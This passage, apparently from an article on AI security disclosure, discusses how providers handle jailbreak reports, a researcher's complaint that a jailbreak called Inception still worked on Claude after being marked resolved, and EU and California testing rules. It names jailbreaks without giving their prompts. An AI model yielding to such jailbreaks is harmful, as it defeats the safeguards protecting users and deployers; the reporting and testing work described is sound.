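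Cullen wrote the notice, which credits a different outside reporter for each jailbreak. It mainly identifies the affected companies and doesn't list specific products, so it is less useful to a shop that wants to know whether its own bot is vulnerable. The shop could look up the version number of ordinary software and install the fix, but an assistant's vulnerability may depend on the model, the provider's classifiers and the shop's system prompt, all of which can change separately.

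It is also less clear when a jailbreak is fixed than when a programming error is, since a company can often show that the faulty code is gone. A provider might call a jailbreak resolved because it has blocked the exact prompt, trained a classifier on similar prompts or decided that the answer isn't harmful enough to matter. The person who reported it may reasonably expect more.

In December 2026, a researcher complained that Anthropic had marked a jailbreak as "resolved" when it still worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises the complaint and links to an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. In July, the researcher and collaborators at CERT had described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported them to Anthropic, which classed both as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market flotation, the researcher retried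 one of them, known as Inception, and exactly the same prompts worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer further reports.

This account comes only from the researcher, and a single successful retest could have other explanations. The fix may have worked on an older model and been lost in a newer one, or it may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it. But if the original prompts still work regularly, the failure is hard to excuse, because regression testing is meant to catch such failures. The researcher argues that even a very basic blocklist would have been enough.

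Anthropic could settle the matter by running the original prompts 100 times on the current public version of Claude and telling the researcher how many replies were harmful. More generally, providers could tell people who report jailbreaks what "resolved" means, which models the fix covers and whether their regression tests now include the jailbreak. They could also agree with the researcher on a date after which the researcher may publish. Providers could do all this without revealing how their classifiers work.

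A provider that replies slowly to jailbreak reports, or not at all, can weaken its other defences. If a report gets neither a fix nor an answer, some researchers will publish the jailbreak, partly to force the company to act. Sending a useful reply takes a provider much less work than finding the same jailbreak itself.

### Legal duties to test

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that covers the most powerful models. Providers must test these models to identify and reduce the risks, and document the work. The Act doesn't specify how many turns or attempts a test should include. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, goes further and asks for safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

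A law California passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played. The law gives the public more information about testing but lets developers choose the tests.

These rules focus on severe harm from powerful models, so they would do little to make a shoe shop test its bot for unauthorised discounts. The shop's main incentive to test is that it may have to honour what the bot promises, as Air Canada had to.
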